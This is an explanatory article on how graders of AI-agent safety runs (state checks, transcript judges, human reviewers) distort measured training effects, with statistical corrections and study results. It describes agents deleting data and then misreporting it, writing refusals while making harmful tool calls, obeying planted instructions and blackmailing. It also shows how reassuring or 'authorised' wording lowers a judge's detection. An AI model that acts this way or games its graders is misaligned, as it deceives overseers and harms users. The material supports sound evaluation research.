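# How the choice of grader changes measured effects of agent safety training

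## What a grader does when a safety training method is tested

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by using software tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. The user states the goal in ordinary language. The model writes a command for one of its tools (a tool call), the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step, until it stops and reports back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the tools and the code that joins them to the model "scaffolding". A chatbot mostly causes harm through a person who acts on its words, but an agent can delete a file or send a payment itself, and nobody can filter a deletion after the fact. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 40 agent safety benchmarks, stresses this difference.

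Developers train the underlying model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from a huge amount of text and other data. In post-training, developers refine it for particular uses by training it further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning) or by rewarding some outputs and penalising others (reinforcement learning). Safety training here means post-training meant to make the agent do less harm. It might use examples of an agent declining a dangerous task, or reward runs that end without damage.

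To find out whether such training worked, researchers run the agent on a fixed set of tasks, train it, and run it on the same tasks again. Each run leaves a trajectory: the record of the agent's messages, its tool calls and the tools' replies. A grader then turns each finished run into a safety score. The share of runs that the grader marks unsafe is the unsafe rate. Where the tasks include an attacker, for instance someone who has planted instructions in a web page that the agent will read, researchers usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked runs in which the grader finds that the attacker's goal was met. The training effect is a subtraction:

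training effect = unsafe rate before training − unsafe rate after training

If a grader marks 80 of 200 runs unsafe before training and 50 of 200 afterwards, the unsafe rate has fallen from 40% to 25% and the training effect is 15 percentage points. A negative effect would mean the agent had become less safe.

The measured effect of safety training is the difference between two rates, and both come from the grader. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when agents were trained first for safety and then for helpfulness, 84% of the safety gain survived the second round. A language model assigned the safety scores, so the 84% figure depends on that model's scoring.

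### One run, three verdicts

Suppose a user tells an agent that a server's disk is nearly full and asks it to free 20 gigabytes. The agent lists the largest folders and deletes a 31-gigabyte one named "old_exports" without opening it. The folder held the only copy of a client's invoices, but the agent reports that it cleared out temporary files and that no important data was affected.

The run is invented but plausible. *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn* (Habbe, 2026) describes how a developer wanted to clear junk from a computer and an AI assistant deleted 700 gigabytes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* appears to cover the same incident.

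A state check is code that inspects the environment or the logged tool calls after a run and tests for a specified harmful effect. Here, before any agent attempted the task, the task's author wrote a script that tests whether the operating system's files and the user's documents folder still exist. Both do, so the script returns "safe". If it had also checked for "old_exports", it would have returned "unsafe", whatever the agent wrote in its report.

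A transcript judge is a language model that reads the trajectory and scores its safety against written instructions. Suppose that under those instructions, a run is unsafe if the agent destroys data without the user's consent. The judge may return "unsafe" because the agent ran a delete command and the transcript shows no step in which it looked inside the folder. But a judge that accepts the closing report will pass the run, since the report calls the contents temporary files, the user did ask for space, and the folder's name suggests leftovers.

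A human grader who reads the same trajectory may decline to give a verdict, because it doesn't show what the folder contained. If the grader can phone the server's owner, they will grade the trajectory "unsafe" and count the false report as a second fault.

These verdicts differ mainly because the graders use different evidence. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. In its example, an agent ends by writing "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

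A state check works well, but only for effects that its author anticipated. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025), a suite of 356 agent tasks, uses scripts that inspect the final files, databases and websites for outcomes such as a deleted protected file or a posted secret. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) matches 125 forbidden-action rules, written for 86 tasks, against tool calls and the logs of the services that the agent used. Either design can miss an unforeseen route to the same harm. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of a check that inspects one destination path and passes a run in which the agent writes the stolen file under another name. A grader that inspects only the final state may also be unable to tell a deleted file from one that never existed.

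A state check finds little when an unsafe attempt fails. If the server had refused the delete command for lack of permission, the disk would be unchanged. The trajectory would still include the attempt, any refusal, and any reasoning the agent wrote down, and a transcript judge can count all of these. Vijayvargiya and colleagues added a transcript judge to their suite for this reason and gave it separate labels for unsafe acts the agent completed and those it only attempted.

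A trajectory can mislead a grader because the agent wrote part of it. An agent can refuse in writing and make the harmful tool call in the same step. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found a written refusal alongside 33.6% of the harmful tool calls that models made. A judge that goes by the text will count those runs as refusals. Transcript judges also miss violations. In tests by Ye and colleagues, a plain model judge missed 44% of the safety violations that a pipeline with coded rules had caught.

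Anthropic considers human graders the gold standard but also slow and expensive, so researchers mostly use them to check the other two kinds of grader. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had two experts label 100 GPT-4o trajectories. The experts agreed 94% of the time and marked 71.7% of the trajectories unsafe. The suite's own judge, GPT-4.1, marked 35.9% unsafe, and a smaller model that other researchers had fine-tuned for safety judging marked 81.5%. GPT-4.1 often missed cases in which the agent carried out an unsafe request without agreeing to it in words. It also tended to treat a superficial tool error as proof that the agent had never reached the dangerous part of the task.

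### Three ways a conclusion can change

A grader that is too lenient or too strict can still give an accurate before-and-after comparison, because an error that affects both rates equally cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The choice of grader matters when graders disagree about what the training changed. The invented figures below show one untrained agent and three training methods, each scored by a state check and by a transcript judge.

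| Agent | Unsafe rate, state check | Unsafe rate, transcript judge | Effect, state check | Effect, transcript judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 50% | | |
| After refusal training | 20% | 20% | +10 points | +30 points |
| After backup training | 15% | 40% | +15 points | +10 points |
| After report training | 34% | 35% | −4 points | +15 points |

Refusal training teaches the agent to decline risky jobs. Many of the untrained agent's risky attempts failed anyway, so the state check never counted them and shows less improvement after training. The method helps under both graders, but the measured effect is three times as large under the judge. Someone deciding whether the method is worth the legitimate work it makes the agent refuse could reach opposite decisions depending on which grader they used.

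Backup training teaches the agent to copy data before deleting it. The data survives, so the state check scores the method above refusal training. The transcript judge still penalizes most deletions made without consent, and it scores backup training well below refusal training.

With report training, the effect changes sign. After learning from examples full of careful, reassuring prose, the agent deletes slightly more than before but describes its deletions better, and the judge gives it credit for the descriptions.

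Real scores show all three patterns, though in comparisons between models. Vijayvargiya and colleagues scored the same runs of seven models with their coded rules and with their transcript judge, leaving out runs in which the agent never reached the dangerous part of the task. o3-mini was the least safe model under the judge, with an unsafe rate of 72.73%, but the safest under the rules, at 32.32%. Its top rank under the rules means little by itself, because five of the seven models scored within about half a point of one another. The change in its gap with Claude Sonnet 3.7 is more informative. o3-mini's unsafe rate was more than 21 points higher under the judge, but the two models were level under the rules.

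The unsafe rate falls from 65.80% for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 52.58% for GPT-5 under the judge, but rises from 32.64% to 52.15% under the rules. A likely reason is that a more capable agent completes more tasks, including harmful ones, and the rules count only completed harm. This is not a training effect as defined above, since OpenAI changed far more than safety training between the two models. But safety training can also change an agent's competence, so the two rates could also move in opposite directions when one agent is tested before and after that training.

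Two graders can also give the same unsafe rate while disagreeing about individual runs. Both graders gave Claude Sonnet 4 an unsafe rate of 49.06%, but on about 15% of tasks the judge passed a run that the rules had flagged. For the totals to match, the judge must have flagged roughly as many runs that the rules had passed.

### A different grader or a different benchmark

A benchmark consists of tasks, an environment, a grader and a formula that turns the grader's verdicts into a headline number. When two benchmarks give different results for the same training method, any of these parts may be responsible. To isolate the effect of the grader, researchers have to score the same stored trajectories again with a different grader, which is called re-grading.

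AgentAlign, a method of fine-tuning agents for safety, shows how a conclusion can depend on the choice of tasks. Its developers reported that it barely reduced the agent's usefulness on the harmless tasks of a benchmark called AgentHarm. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a small model trained with the method on more demanding tool-use benchmarks. The model's score fell from 64% to 17% on one benchmark and from about 86% to 65% on another. The two evaluations used different tasks, so their disagreement cannot be attributed to the grader. The drop also matters for interpreting safety scores, because an agent that has largely lost the ability to use tools will do little damage for a state check to find.

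The most thorough evidence on swapping whole benchmarks comes from Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, who ran agent-safety benchmarks with their official code on up to 22 models. Eighteen models completed all three of the following:

- R-Judge gives the model 571 stored agent records and asks whether each is safe or unsafe, so the model under test is itself acting as a transcript judge.
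- InjecAgent plants hostile instructions in the results of tool calls, and a coded rule scores whether the model obeys them.
- AgentHarm gives the model harmful multi-step tasks, and a grader that relies partly on a language model scores how much of each task it completes. A refusal counts as safe, and so does a botched attempt.

The three benchmarks rank the 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B comes first on AgentHarm, with a safety score of 0.89 out of 1. It comes second to last on InjecAgent and last on R-Judge specificity (the share of harmless records that a model correctly passes), with a score of 0.04. GPT-4.1-nano comes first on InjecAgent and thirteenth on AgentHarm. Wang and colleagues object to using one benchmark's score as a stand-in for another's. They do not conclude that any of the benchmarks is invalid, since each measures a different behaviour. They also warn about small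 samples. With seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety had seemed to trade off, with a rank correlation of −0.64 (−1 would mean exactly opposite orders, +1 identical ones). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

The audit also found that a formula can mislead when every individual verdict is scored correctly. R-Judge's headline metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" answers that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records caught). A model that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of unsafe records, π, which gives

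F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, the share of unsafe records, π, is 0.527, so a model that answers "unsafe" to everything gets an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with usable answers scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Training any of these five to answer "unsafe" to everything would raise its F1 by at least 0.12, even though it could no longer tell them apart. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe ones, would be 0.5, the same as random guessing.

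Changing only the grader had a much smaller effect on rankings in the same audit. Wang and colleagues used a second grader on two further tests, one of blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios and one of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals). The rank correlations between the graders were 0.97 and 0.98. Agreement was lower on AgentHarm, at 0.69, when a Gemini model judged refusals. The two high correlations support comparisons between very different models. On the blackmail and leaking test, Mistral-Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. Across a spread that wide, two graders can differ by several points on every model and still produce nearly the same order, but a training effect may itself be only several points.

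## When grader error cancels out and when it creates or hides an effect

A grader can miss unsafe runs or flag safe ones. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of truly unsafe runs that it flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of truly safe runs that it passes. Measuring either rate requires a definition of "unsafe" and a more trustworthy way of applying it than the grader, such as careful expert review. A state check that looks only at completed harm may be close to perfect if the definition covers only completed harm, but it has low sensitivity if the definition also includes failed attempts.

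Let p be the true unsafe rate. The grader correctly flags a share Se of the unsafe runs, which contributes Se·p to its total. It also flags a share 1 − Sp of the safe runs by mistake, which contributes (1 − Sp)(1 − p). The measured unsafe rate, q, is the sum:

q = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

The formula comes from medical testing, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that judge answers. One of the paper's examples uses a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. A safety grader with those values would overstate the unsafe rate whenever the true rate is below 75%, because false alarms would then outnumber misses. An agent that is unsafe in 5% of its runs would be graded unsafe in 33% of them.

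### Equal error shrinks the effect

Now suppose that Se and Sp are the same for the untrained and the trained agent. Rearranged, the formula reads q = (Se + Sp − 1)p + (1 − Sp). The last term doesn't depend on the agent, so it drops out when one measured rate is subtracted from the other:

q_before − q_after = (Se + Sp − 1)(p_before − p_after)

The measured training effect is the true effect times Se + Sp − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that flags safe and unsafe runs equally often has a J of 0, so the measured effect is zero. Between those values, the measured effect is smaller than the true effect but has the same sign. The sign reverses only if J is negative, which means the grader flags safe runs more often than unsafe ones. With the sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7 above, J is 0.6, and a true fall from 40% to 20% appears as a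 fall from 54% to 42%.

Real judges can shrink effects more than that. On the GPT-4o trajectories that experts labelled for *OpenAgentSafety*, the suite's own judge flagged about half as many runs as the experts did. By the formula, its J was 0.50 or less, whatever the mix of misses and false alarms. If its error rates stayed the same through training, the measured improvement would be at most half the real one, and a modest improvement could be indistinguishable from sampling noise.

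Percentage reductions are especially sensitive to false alarms when harm is rare. If an agent's true unsafe rate falls from 2% to 1%, a grader that catches every unsafe run but wrongly flags 1% of safe runs will show a fall from 2.98% to 1.99%. A method that halved the harm then appears to have cut it by only a third. A simulation study of vaccine trials, *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, found the same pattern. Imperfect sensitivity hardly mattered when it was equal in both groups and specificity was perfect, but with a specificity of 0.99 (a 1% false-alarm rate), the vaccine in every scenario looked less effective than it was.

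### Error that changes with training

Grader error does not cancel out if the grader's error rates differ between the untrained and the trained agent, which is called differential grader error. Two invented examples illustrate this, each with 1,000 runs before training and 1,000 after. In both, specificity stays at 0.95 and only sensitivity changes.

| Example | Truly unsafe runs | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Measured unsafe rate |
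|---|---|---|---|---|
| False gain, before (Se 0.9) | 400 | 360 | 30 | 39% |
| False gain, after (Se 0.6) | 400 | 240 | 30 | 27% |
| Hidden gain, before (Se 0.5) | 300 | 150 | 35 | 18.5% |
| Hidden gain, after (Se 0.9) | 200 | 180 | 40 | 22% |

In the false gain, training does not change how unsafe the agent is, but the grader misses more of the harm afterward, so the agent appears to improve by 12 points. In the hidden gain, training removes a third of the unsafe runs, but the grader catches a larger share of those that remain, so the agent appears to get 3.5 points worse. Over all 2,000 runs, the grader gives the right verdict 87% of the time in the false gain and 88% in the hidden one, so overall accuracy would not have revealed either error.

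The number that matters is the grader's net error in each arm of the comparison, where the two arms are the untrained and the trained agent. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, writes it as b, the false alarms minus the misses, both as shares of all runs:

b = (1 − Sp)(1 − p) − (1 − Se)p

measured effect − true effect = b_before − b_after

In the false gain, b goes from −1 point to −13 points, and the 12-point difference is the whole of the reported improvement.

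Safety training could plausibly cause such shifts, since it changes how an agent writes as well as what it does. If a judge scores careful, reassuring prose more favorably, as in the earlier example of report training, its sensitivity falls once the agent has learned to write that way. Training that rewards an agent for explaining each step before taking it could instead raise the judge's sensitivity, by making the remaining violations easier to spot.

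In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested how apologies affect models that judge chat responses. They asked 11 judge models which of two versions of a response was safer. The versions were identical except for a fixed apology at the start of one, so the right answer was always a tie. Nine judges favoured the apologetic version by a net 39 points or more, and GPT-4 Turbo chose it almost every time, while Command R tended to prefer the version without it. In a more realistic test, the judges compared responses from two different models. Adding the apology to one model's responses shifted its win rate by 10 to 15 points with five of the judges. These results show that wording alone can change a safety verdict, but the size of the shift is weak evidence of what training does to a current judge, because the researchers inserted the apology by hand and the judges are now old.

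Sensitivity is an average over different kinds of harm, so it can also change when the mix of harms changes, even if the grader detects each kind as well as before. If a state check catches 95% of unauthorised deletions and 30% of data leaks, preventing 100 deletions lowers the count of flagged runs by 95, while preventing 100 leaks lowers it by only 30. Coded graders can therefore have differential error even though they ignore the agent's prose.

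In Crayton's own measurements, six chat models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, and follow-up prompts then put varying pressure on them. An automatic scorer, which used coded rules and a judge model for ambiguous cases, checked whether each response made an unsupported claim. In a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer reached an F1 of 0.916 against a reference model, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. With 48 responses per prompt, a spread that wide could be chance.

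Better evidence comes from 300 model-question pairs that Crayton scored under several prompts. Compared with a neutral prompt, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points under the automatic scorer, but by only 2.3 points under a reference language model, and that smaller increase could have been zero. The scorer therefore overstated the effect by 7.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 12.8) relative to the reference model's labels. Labels from a second model, made by another developer, also gave an increase of 2.3 points. In two other comparisons, the effect had the same direction under the scorer and the reference model.

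A school trial offers a closer parallel to training, because the intervention changed how its subjects wrote. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) had eight language models rescore essays from a randomised trial of literacy lessons with 5,494 pupils. The original human scores had given an effect of 0.44, and the models' scores gave smaller effects, between 0.19 and 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores, at 0.73, gave a fairly modest effect, while the model that gave the largest effect had a correlation of only 0.65. Agreement with the human raters on individual essays poorly predicted which model's effect would be closest to the human result.

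Yang and Wang also simulated a drug study with a true effect of 1.0, in which annotators decided from patients' notes whether each patient had suffered a side effect. The least accurate annotator, who flipped 15% of labels at random, came closest to the true effect, with an estimate of 0.62. A second annotator was right 93.6% of the time but missed 25% of side effects among treated patients and 1% among untreated patients, which produced an estimate of 0.37. A third was about as accurate as the second but missed side effects mostly among untreated patients, which produced an estimate of 1.43.

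### How far a change of grader can move the effect

Researchers often know the rate at which two graders agree without having the second grader's verdict on every run. That rate alone still limits how much the measured training effect can differ between the two graders. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, prove such a bound for details of a run that should not matter, such as the order in which the software lists the agent's tools. Their argument applies unchanged to a change of grader, though they do not use it that way.

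Take n stored trajectories from the untrained agent and n from the trained one. Let d_before be the share of the untrained agent's runs on which graders G and H give different verdicts, and d_after the same share for the trained agent. Then

|effect under G − effect under H| ≤ d_before + d_after

The proof takes three steps:

1. Replacing G's verdict with H's on a single run changes that agent's unsafe rate by 1/n if the graders disagree, and by nothing if they agree.
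2. The unsafe rate before training can therefore move by at most d_before, and the rate after training by at most d_after.
3. The training effect is one rate minus the other, so it can move by at most the sum.

Switching from G to H changes the measured effect by the full d_before + d_after only when every disagreement pushes the effect in the same direction. This happens if H is stricter in every disagreement about the untrained agent and more lenient in every disagreement about the trained agent, or the reverse. Because the change can't exceed this sum, an effect that is larger than the sum under G must have the same sign under H.

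The bound can be large even when graders agree on most runs. Two graders who agree on 94% of runs in each arm, the agreement rate of the *OpenAgentSafety* experts, could report training effects up to 12 points apart. In Bounite and Iklassov's example, the bound was 25.8 points, while the measured effects of the defence they were testing were 4.5 and 1.8 points.

The effects measured by two graders will rarely differ by the maximum, because many disagreements offset one another. In the false gain above, the grader's verdicts differ from the truth on 7% of runs before training and 19% after, so the bound allows a distortion of 26 points, but the actual distortion is 12. Anyone who has both graders' verdicts on all the runs can compute both effects directly, without the bound. The bound is useful when nobody has run a grader on the full set but someone has measured its agreement in both arms.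 Measuring agreement only on the untrained agent leaves d_after unknown. The bound covers only the runs in hand, so it does not account for sampling error.

### Separating strictness from disagreement about training

When several graders have scored the same runs, a regression can separate how strict each grader is in general from how it responds to the trained agent. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, developed such a model at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. They wrote it for scores from 1 to 10 and for two competing language models. With safe-or-unsafe verdicts, and with the untrained and trained agents in place of the two models, it becomes

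log-odds that grader g marks a run of agent a unsafe = β0 + β1(g) + β2(a) + β3(g, a)

The log-odds of an event with probability x is the logarithm of x/(1 − x), and β0 is a baseline. The grader term, β1, is higher for stricter graders, which raises their unsafe rates for both agents. The agent term, β2, captures the difference between the untrained and trained agents that is common to all graders. The interaction term, β3, captures any effect specific to one pairing of grader and agent. If the interaction is zero, every grader measures the same training effect on the log-odds scale, however much their unsafe rates differ. Otherwise, the conclusion about the training depends on the grader.

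In *OpenAgentSafety*, the judge and the coded rules disagreed about whether GPT-4o or GPT-5 was safer. This implies a large interaction between grader and model, because a difference in strictness alone could not produce opposite signs.

Ordinary agreement statistics mix the two kinds of disagreement. In a simulated example, Dubois and colleagues computed Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement among several raters, and got a value below zero, which suggests serious disagreement. When they removed each grader's general strictness from the model, agreement rose substantially. Graders can thus disagree about many runs and still find the same training effect. A high agreement rate also does not rule out an interaction that distorts the measured effect.

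Because the model is Bayesian, it returns a range of plausible values for each term instead of a single estimate. With a few hundred runs, this range helps show whether the interaction is too uncertain to support a conclusion. Dubois and colleagues simulated a test of whether judges favour models from their own family. They found the pattern, but the ranges overlapped and they called for more data. All their examples use simulated scores, so the paper shows how to look for an interaction but not how large interactions usually are.

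Training can have the same effect under two graders on the log-odds scale but different effects in percentage points. Suppose training halves the odds of an unsafe verdict under both a strict grader and a lenient one, so the interaction between grader and training is zero. The strict grader's unsafe rate might fall from 50% to 33%, and the lenient grader's from 10% to 5%, which are effects of about 17 and 5 points. Someone who cares about percentage points should therefore convert the fitted model back into a percentage-point effect for each grader. A nonzero interaction also doesn't prove that a grader's error changed with training, because two graders with constant but unequal error shrink the true effect by different amounts, which can produce an interaction too.

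### Correcting the measured rates

Neither the bound nor the regression identifies which grader is right. For that, researchers need trusted labels on some of the runs, usually from people. With labels they can estimate Se and Sp and solve the measured-rate formula for the true rate:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for disease screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). In the false-gain example, it recovers the true rates if it uses each arm's own sensitivity. It gives (0.39 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.40 before training and (0.27 − 0.05)/0.55 = 0.40 after training, so there is no gain after correction.

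Estimating sensitivity only on the untrained agent and using it for both arms, to save on labelling, can make the error in the measured effect larger. In the false gain, the trained agent's measured 27% becomes about 26%, and the reported improvement grows from 12 points to 14. In the hidden gain, a false deterioration of 3.5 points becomes one of nearly 8. This happens because the correction divides by J to undo the shrinkage, which enlarges any uncorrected difference in error along with the real effect. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply the correction separately within each group, and use overall values only where they can assume that error is the same in both.

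*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the shortcut failing on real data. Two chat models answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. A judge model, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared labels widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Using separate labels for each model removed the confident error, but the resulting interval, −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them. On mathematics questions, however, shared labels gave a confidently wrong answer even though the interval for the difference in J included zero, so a reassuring difference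 does not guarantee a correct result.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when the true rate differs between the labelled runs and the runs under test, as it should after successful training, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this in an experiment that varied the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction stayed close to the truth, while the paper's own method was off by up to 14 points. Labels from the untrained agent can therefore be used to correct results for a trained agent that has become much safer, but not for one whose unsafe runs have become easier or harder to recognise. Only labels from the trained agent can show whether that has happened.

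Fiedler got the most dependable results from PPI++, a refinement of prediction-powered inference. For each agent, it starts from the unsafe rate in a human-labelled sample of runs, then adjusts that rate using the difference between the judge's unsafe rates on the unlabelled and labelled runs. If the judge is poor, PPI++ gives the adjustment little weight and relies mostly on the human labels, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction becomes erratic as J approaches zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more precise. PPI++ still did poorly on the biology questions, where it got the direction right but estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points.

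All of these methods need many human labels from both arms. With 48 labelled responses per prompt, Crayton's corrected estimate for one comparison was 3.2 points, with an interval from −15 to +20. Lee and colleagues calculate that estimating a single rate to within about 5 points takes about 200 labels in one typical case, and a training effect involves two rates. Researchers who need that many labels might do better to use them directly and drop the judge. Lee and colleagues found that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected judge beats the same number of human labels used alone, even with unlimited runs for the judge to score. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers, met this condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. Many agent benchmarks have only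 a few hundred tasks, so having people label every run in both arms may be simpler.

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, avoid the need for trusted labels by combining three or more imperfect graders and inferring each one's error rates from the pattern of agreement among them. The method assumes that the graders err independently, given the true label and the observable features of the text. Transcript judges could easily violate that assumption. If an agent falsely reports that a deleted folder held only temporary files, and nothing else in the trajectory shows what was in it, three judges may all believe the report, and their agreement would look like evidence that the run was safe.

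## Scoring the same runs from the environment and from the transcript

One way to avoid relying on an agent's own report is to let the grader inspect the environment. In November 2026, Setia and colleagues measured what such a grader and a transcript judge each miss on the same runs. They used one language model, with the same definitions of harm and the same reasoning setting, and varied what it could see:

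- The transcript judge read the task, the agent's tool calls and its final message, then gave a verdict in one response.
- The state reader saw none of the agent's tool calls or messages. It had read-only tools for inspecting the environment, and it worked out which harms to look for before checking for them.
- The combined judge had the state reader's tools and the trajectory as well.

None of the studies in this section trained an agent, so they provide only indirect evidence about training effects. But they do show which harms a grader misses, and the grader would also miss any reductions in those harms.

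The runs came from three environments. In the first, an agent with command-line access to a file system copied private files, logged keystrokes or damaged documents, and harm occurred in 44 of 45 runs. The researchers varied how the agent caused the harm, for instance by having it copy a stolen file to a different folder. In the second, an agent using a web browser stole passwords and card details or tampered with the user's saved profile, and harm occurred in 22 of 75 runs. The third was OS-Harm, a benchmark split equally among harmful requests from the user, instructions planted by an outsider, and the agent's own mistakes. It has 150 recorded runs of an agent operating a desktop computer, and human annotators marked 61 of them unsafe.

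For the file system and the browser, the ground truth came from a separate checker that had administrator access to the live environment and did not use either judge's output. OS-Harm separates evidence from the environment and evidence from the transcript less cleanly. Its annotators worked from the trajectories, so they could have missed harm that was visible only in the environment. The state reader used recorded screens and the original files instead of a live computer, and the transcript judge received a caption of the final screen.

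### Which harms each grader missed

Both graders gave a verdict on 127 harmful runs.

| Environment | Harmful runs | Caught by both | State reader only | Transcript judge only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 44 | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Browser | 22 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| All | 127 | 66 | 33 | 10 | 18 |

The state reader caught more harms than the transcript judge in the file system (89% against 68%) and the browser (95% against 23%). On OS-Harm it caught slightly fewer (64% against 67%) and raised more false alarms, flagging 14 of 86 harmless runs where the transcript judge flagged 6. Neither grader raised a false alarm in the file system or the browser, but this is weak evidence of high specificity, because the file system had only one harmless run and the state reader gave no verdict on 26 of the 53 harmless browser runs.

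Most of the harms that only the state reader caught looked harmless in the trajectory. In one browser run, the agent replaced the user's payment card with a decoy. The trajectory showed that the agent saved a card, but not that the user's card was gone.

Eight of the ten harms that only the transcript judge caught were OS-Harm runs in which the agent complied with a harmful instruction without changing the environment. The label on one of the other two is doubtful, because the malicious entries that the agent supposedly added to a system file may already have been there. The harms that neither grader caught include a keylogger that had not yet taken effect when the state reader ran.

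Across the three environments, the graders disagreed on 53 of the 241 runs that both had scored. In the file system and the browser, the state reader was stricter in 27 of 29 disagreements, and it was right in all 27. On OS-Harm, it was stricter in 15 of 24 disagreements, but nine of those 15 were false alarms. The graders agreed on 123 OS-Harm runs, but both were wrong on 19 of them, with 14 missed harms and 5 false alarms.

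### What these misses would do to a training effect

On OS-Harm, J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) is 0.60 for the transcript judge and 0.48 for the state reader. If each grader's error rates stayed the same through training, a true improvement of 20 points would appear as 12 points under the transcript judge and 9.5 under the state reader. In the browser the order reverses, and the same improvement would appear as about 4.5 points under the transcript judge and 19 under the state reader. Neither kind of evidence is therefore the safer default, though these figures are based on a few dozen harms in each environment.

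One compromise is to call a run unsafe if either grader flags it. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) scores 716 coding tasks this way, using coded rules and a judge that can add violations but cannot remove those the rules find. With the two graders that Setia and colleagues tested, this approach catches 86% of harms across all three environments, compared with 60% for the transcript judge alone and 78% for the state reader alone. But on OS-Harm it also raises false alarms to 15 of 86, leaving J at 0.60, the same as for the transcript judge alone. Combining the graders there would catch more harm than using the transcript judge alone, but it would not measure a training effect any better.

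The browser runs show how a change in the mix of harms could make the assumption of constant error false. Twelve of the 22 harmful browser runs involved damage to the user's saved profile. The transcript judge caught none of the twelve, and the state reader caught eleven. If training prevented those twelve harms and changed nothing else, the true number of harmful runs would fall from 22 to 10. The state reader's count would fall from 21 to 10, and the transcript judge's would stay at 5.

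Training an agent to ignore planted instructions would produce a somewhat larger measured improvement under the transcript judge than under the state reader. On OS-Harm, the transcript judge caught all 12 successful prompt injections (cases in which the agent obeyed planted instructions), while the state reader caught 9. The eight OS-Harm runs that changed nothing in the environment would contribute to the measured effect only under the transcript judge.

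The measured unsafe rate also depends on how researchers count runs without a verdict. In the browser, the state reader abstained on 26 runs, all of them harmless. Counting those runs as safe gives an unsafe rate of 28%, close to the true 29%, while dropping them gives 43%. If training led agents to leave the environment in a state that was easier or harder to interpret, the number of abstentions could change, which would shift the rate that excludes them without any change in harm.

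### Wording that may change the transcript judge's verdict

On two file-system tasks, Setia and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions but kept the harmful command and its result the same. The agent performed each task three times under each of five wordings, and the harm occurred in all 30 runs. The transcript judge caught it in 4 of 6 runs when the instructions called for a short closing confirmation, and in 1 of 6 when they also presented the work as authorised. The state reader caught it in all 30 runs.

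The drop from 4 to 1 is not statistically significant (p = 0.24), and all of it came from one of the two tasks. The trajectories also differed slightly, because the agent sometimes ran extra commands to check its work. However, the judge's written reasons are consistent with the same effect. In 27 of the 31 missed harms that the researchers could analyse in the file system and the browser, the judge's explanation used words about authorisation, following instructions or routine work. It described the action as "as instructed" in about half of its misses but in only one of its 35 correct detections. References to an authorised environment were equally common in both groups, so they did not distinguish misses from detections. These figures are keyword counts and cannot establish that the wording caused the misses.

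The effect of misleading text on a training experiment depends on who wrote it. Here the claim of authorisation came from the task instructions, which are the same before and after training. A benchmark with many such claims would lower the judge's sensitivity for both agents and so shrink the measured effect. Grader error would differ between the two agents only if training changed the runs in a way that interacted with those claims, for example if the trained agent repeated them more often.

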